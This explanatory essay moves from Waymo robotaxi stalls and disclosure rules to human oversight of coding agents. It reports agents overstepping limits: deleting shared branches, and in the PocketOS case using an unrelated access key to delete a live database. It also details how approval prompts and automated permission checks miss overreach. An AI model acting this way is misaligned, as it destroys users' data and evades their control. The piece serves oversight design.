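Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to tell the utilities commission how many cars had stalled, calling the figures trade secrets. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later, but the city still couldn't see where each stop happened or how long it lasted. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised but didn't say how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges. The day before, one of its cars had blocked an ambulance responding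 to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to say. Waymo argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That objection is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge whether a company has enough helpers without knowing how many requests need an answer, how long each takes, and how sharply the number can rise.

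California adopted new rules in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials close an area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. The state can also limit a company's fleet size. The 30-second limit doesn't apply to requests from the cars, but companies must describe their response times when they apply for a driverless permit.

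Companies must also report immobilisations, but a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). More than 96% of the stops in the blackout would go unreported under this rule. A car could block an intersection for 20 minutes, get an answer from a remote helper and drive on, and the stop would not appear in the data. The utilities commission separately collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims its quarterly figures are confidential.

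Waymo acted earlier when a storm hit the Bay Area on 18 November 2026. It reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another became disabled elsewhere.

A week earlier, California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. The company then paused freeway rides nationwide. It counted 11 incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The freeway errors were the opposite of those in the blackout, when cars had waited even though they could often have proceeded safely.

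Waymo says its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Even a somewhat smaller reduction would be a large benefit. But the figure covers only crashes, so it excludes harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

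## Coding agents that ask permission before acting

A coding agent can send a person more requests than they can properly answer, as Waymo's cars did in the blackout. The agent is a language model connected to tools that read and change files, run commands and call outside services. It has the same access to the computer as the developer. The developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next one, sometimes hundreds of times. Many agents pause before a risky action and ask the developer to approve it.

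### Doing too much and misjudging the effects

Anthropic keeps a log of misbehaviour by its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ordinary kinds of error. In the first, an overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, a user asked one agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only local ones. In the second, an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it might treat a shared resource as a test copy.

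*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The agent pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, went beyond the task in 50 and used a tool incorrectly in 27. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent.

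Both kinds of error contributed to a data loss in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with one of Anthropic's Claude models and gave the agent a routine task in the staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. When a credential didn't match, the agent searched for another way to proceed and found an access key in an unrelated file. It used the key to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's host. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

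The agent deleted Crane's database, and Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so Crane couldn't have known from a permission prompt displaying the command that he was about to lose his live database.

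### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of answering.

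Prompts are also hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. A plan is easier to assess because it describes the work in ordinary language, and the user knows what they wanted. The 39% rejection rate doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans, since they may reject many only because they want a different design.

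Developers who check an agent's code carefully are often less careful about its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

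Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. Training likewise didn't fully protect doctors from automation bias.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

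To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, which are enough to calculate the rest of this table.

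| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89.0%. Having a person review every command as well as running the check would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the check alone. People caught just 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

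Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain why testers blocked so few dangerous commands early on.

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment set up for the study. They had little to lose from a deleted file and could reasonably have assumed that everything was disposable, so a developer protecting her own database would probably do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, and real mistakes are often less obvious than the planted commands. The results also don't include how many harmless commands each side blocked, so a check that blocked everything would have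 scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. The agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was serious enough to affect a live system, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of tasks.

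### How the automated check works

Anthropic released the check in March 2026 as part of a setting called auto mode. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project, because the developer can review and reverse those edits with version control. A second language model reviews other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. If this model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

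The check has two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks the action, and errs towards blocking. Blocked actions go to the second stage, which reasons about the action before deciding. In March, Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
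| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage blocks 850, and the second releases 810 of them. But the second stage reviews only the actions that the first one blocked, so it can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed, and it can add misses by releasing others. Of the 52 overreaching actions, the first stage alone misses about three, and the two stages together miss about nine. With so few cases, the true combined miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

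To see why Anthropic accepted more misses, suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The first stage alone would then cause about 780 extra needless blocks for each extra dangerous action it stopped. In a session with 200 harmless actions, it would block 17 of them, close to the limit of 20 that brings back the prompts. The two stages together would block about one. A team working on a live payment system might still prefer the stricter setting, since the agent often only has to retry after a needless block.

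In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement on having no checks, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

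### Limits that nobody stated

An automated permission check can't reliably enforce a limit that the user hasn't mentioned. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested the automated checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so.

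While the agents worked, the checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that broke such limits. The researchers then resubmitted the same actions, once with the original request and once with the limits added. The checks' decisions varied somewhat between runs, so the rates for the original request differ from those in the first run.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request, then limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request, then limits stated |
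|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, whereas moving from one stage to two in Anthropic's check reduced one kind but increased the other. Using a stronger model for the check didn't help Codex or Qwen Code, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that wasn't in the request or the results of earlier actions. The agents themselves also behaved better when they knew the limits, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

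The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary work, and the figures for Claude Code come from only 24 out-of-scope actions. The stated limits were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and users may not be able to write limits that good. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested rules that people without a professional software background wrote in plain language. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and their own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or using an automated check. Having the agent propose limits before it starts and letting the user correct them may work better. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

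The check may also need the results of the agent's earlier actions. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. When Yang and colleagues ran ten versions of a check on requests that stated the agent's limits, adding those results cut the share of missed actions from 9% to 2%. Adding them didn't help with the original requests. The owner's name is useful only if the check also has information about whose jobs the agent may cancel. Anthropic had also found that its check did worse on overreaching actions when it was given the agent's explanations and results.

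### Whether agents wear out their overseers

Anthropic responded to tired reviewers by asking them to review less. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that designers should also help people stay capable of reviewing. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", applying Bainbridge's argument about fading skill and attention to a developer who both uses an agent and supervises it.

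Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop like the one in ChatGPT's user ratings. If a company trains an agent on approvals from tired users, it may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

Some researchers want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. An agent could group related changes into one review, leave mechanical checks to software, and ask users to record their own view before seeing its recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. They could also plant known errors, called canaries, and give breaks or more training to reviewers who miss them. The researchers warn that such monitoring could turn into workplace surveillance.

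Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary test, and it supports the claim that reviewers' attention declines within a session. The evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on research into other uses of AI and automation, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and on developers' accounts of their own experience. They haven't tested their remedies together.

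One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise actions partway through a multi-step plan. This difference explains why adapting is harder, but not why it would be impossible. So far, many Claude Code users have responded by turning off the permission prompts.

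Auto mode follows some of this advice by removing routine approvals, which saves the user's attention but also makes the user less involved. After repeated blocks, it returns the decision to a user who may not have looked at the task for an hour, so the agent should explain what it was trying to do, what the check blocked and which options remain.

Fewer permission prompts won't remove the other work of supervising agents. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written.

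### Approving plans instead of actions

A plan lets the user make one decision about the whole task before the agent changes anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers revise plans with their agents and suggest solutions to steer the agents away from problems. The plan is also a good place to state limits, such as which files the agent may delete and who owns them, and an automated check could then enforce those limits.

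But the agent may depart from the plan when something unexpected happens. A plan for the PocketOS task would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume, because the agent did that only after the credential failed. So plan approval works best if the agent has to ask again before doing anything the plan didn't cover. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked, 59% wanted agents to check in when they departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the other developers.

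### Isolated workspaces

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and services the agent can reach. It works even if the user isn't paying attention, and it could prevent a lot of harm. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 42% of the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks involved files outside the project. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using an isolated environment even with the automated check.

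Isolation takes effort to maintain, because agents often need things outside the sandbox to build or test a program. Some tools respond to a failed command by asking the user to run it again without the restriction. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests like this push people to turn the sandbox off. Even with the sandbox on, the agent can delete anything inside it, so the project needs a backup elsewhere.

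PocketOS had separated its practice environment from its live system, but the agent could reach a key that worked on both. Railway offered keys limited to a single project or environment, but this one gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broadest key the easiest to create. Isolation therefore has to cover keys and passwords as well as files.

### Making actions reversible

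If the user can undo an action, the agent doesn't need to ask permission first. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the older route that the agent used deleted data immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to that route and to backups.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. After each command, it also shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state. They tested it with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. The agent detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as a normal part of the task, but they stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them.

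On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and the success rate was about the same. However, the 11 projects had at most 41 lines of code each, which made damage easy to spot. The experiment also didn't test whether real users would reject the three bad sets of changes. Someone tired of approving commands might accept a long list of changes just as readily.

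Undo also can't reverse everything. Once an agent has sent a password or a customer's data to someone else, restoring the files doesn't make it secret again, so YoloFS asks before the agent reads sensitive files. Undo with a time limit, such as Railway's 48 hours, helps only if somebody notices the loss in time. In Zhong and colleagues' study, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that recorded when they found out, and later or not at all in the rest.

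An automated check can also give too much weight to whether an action can be undone. In one run where the request stated the limits, Codex's check approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. For 15 of them, the reasons it gave included that the action was reversible or small. That is a good reason not to interrupt the user, but it doesn't justify deleting a colleague's files when the request forbids it.

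### A short list that always needs a person

Designers can require a person's decision every time an agent is about to do something that nobody can undo. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with a short list of actions that need such a decision. Agents can read anything relevant and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need confirmation to write elsewhere in the user's home directory or submit a job. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code.

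Claude Code has a stricter rule for sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The automated check is designed never to approve this, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own forbidden actions.

The list of actions that need permission has to stay short, or the number of requests will cause the fatigue the list was meant to prevent. It should describe results, such as deleting live data, rather than commands, because the same command may be harmless in a practice environment and disastrous in the live one. The company that hosts the data can often enforce the list best, since it can tell which database a request would delete.

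Even rare prompts need good wording. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, before many prompts had tired them. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing the consequences of an action and whether the user can reverse it. For PocketOS, the prompt could have shown that the command would delete the company's live database, that this wasn't part of the task, and that nobody could undo it. Crane would have had a much better chance of stopping the deletion with that message than with a command and a volume number.
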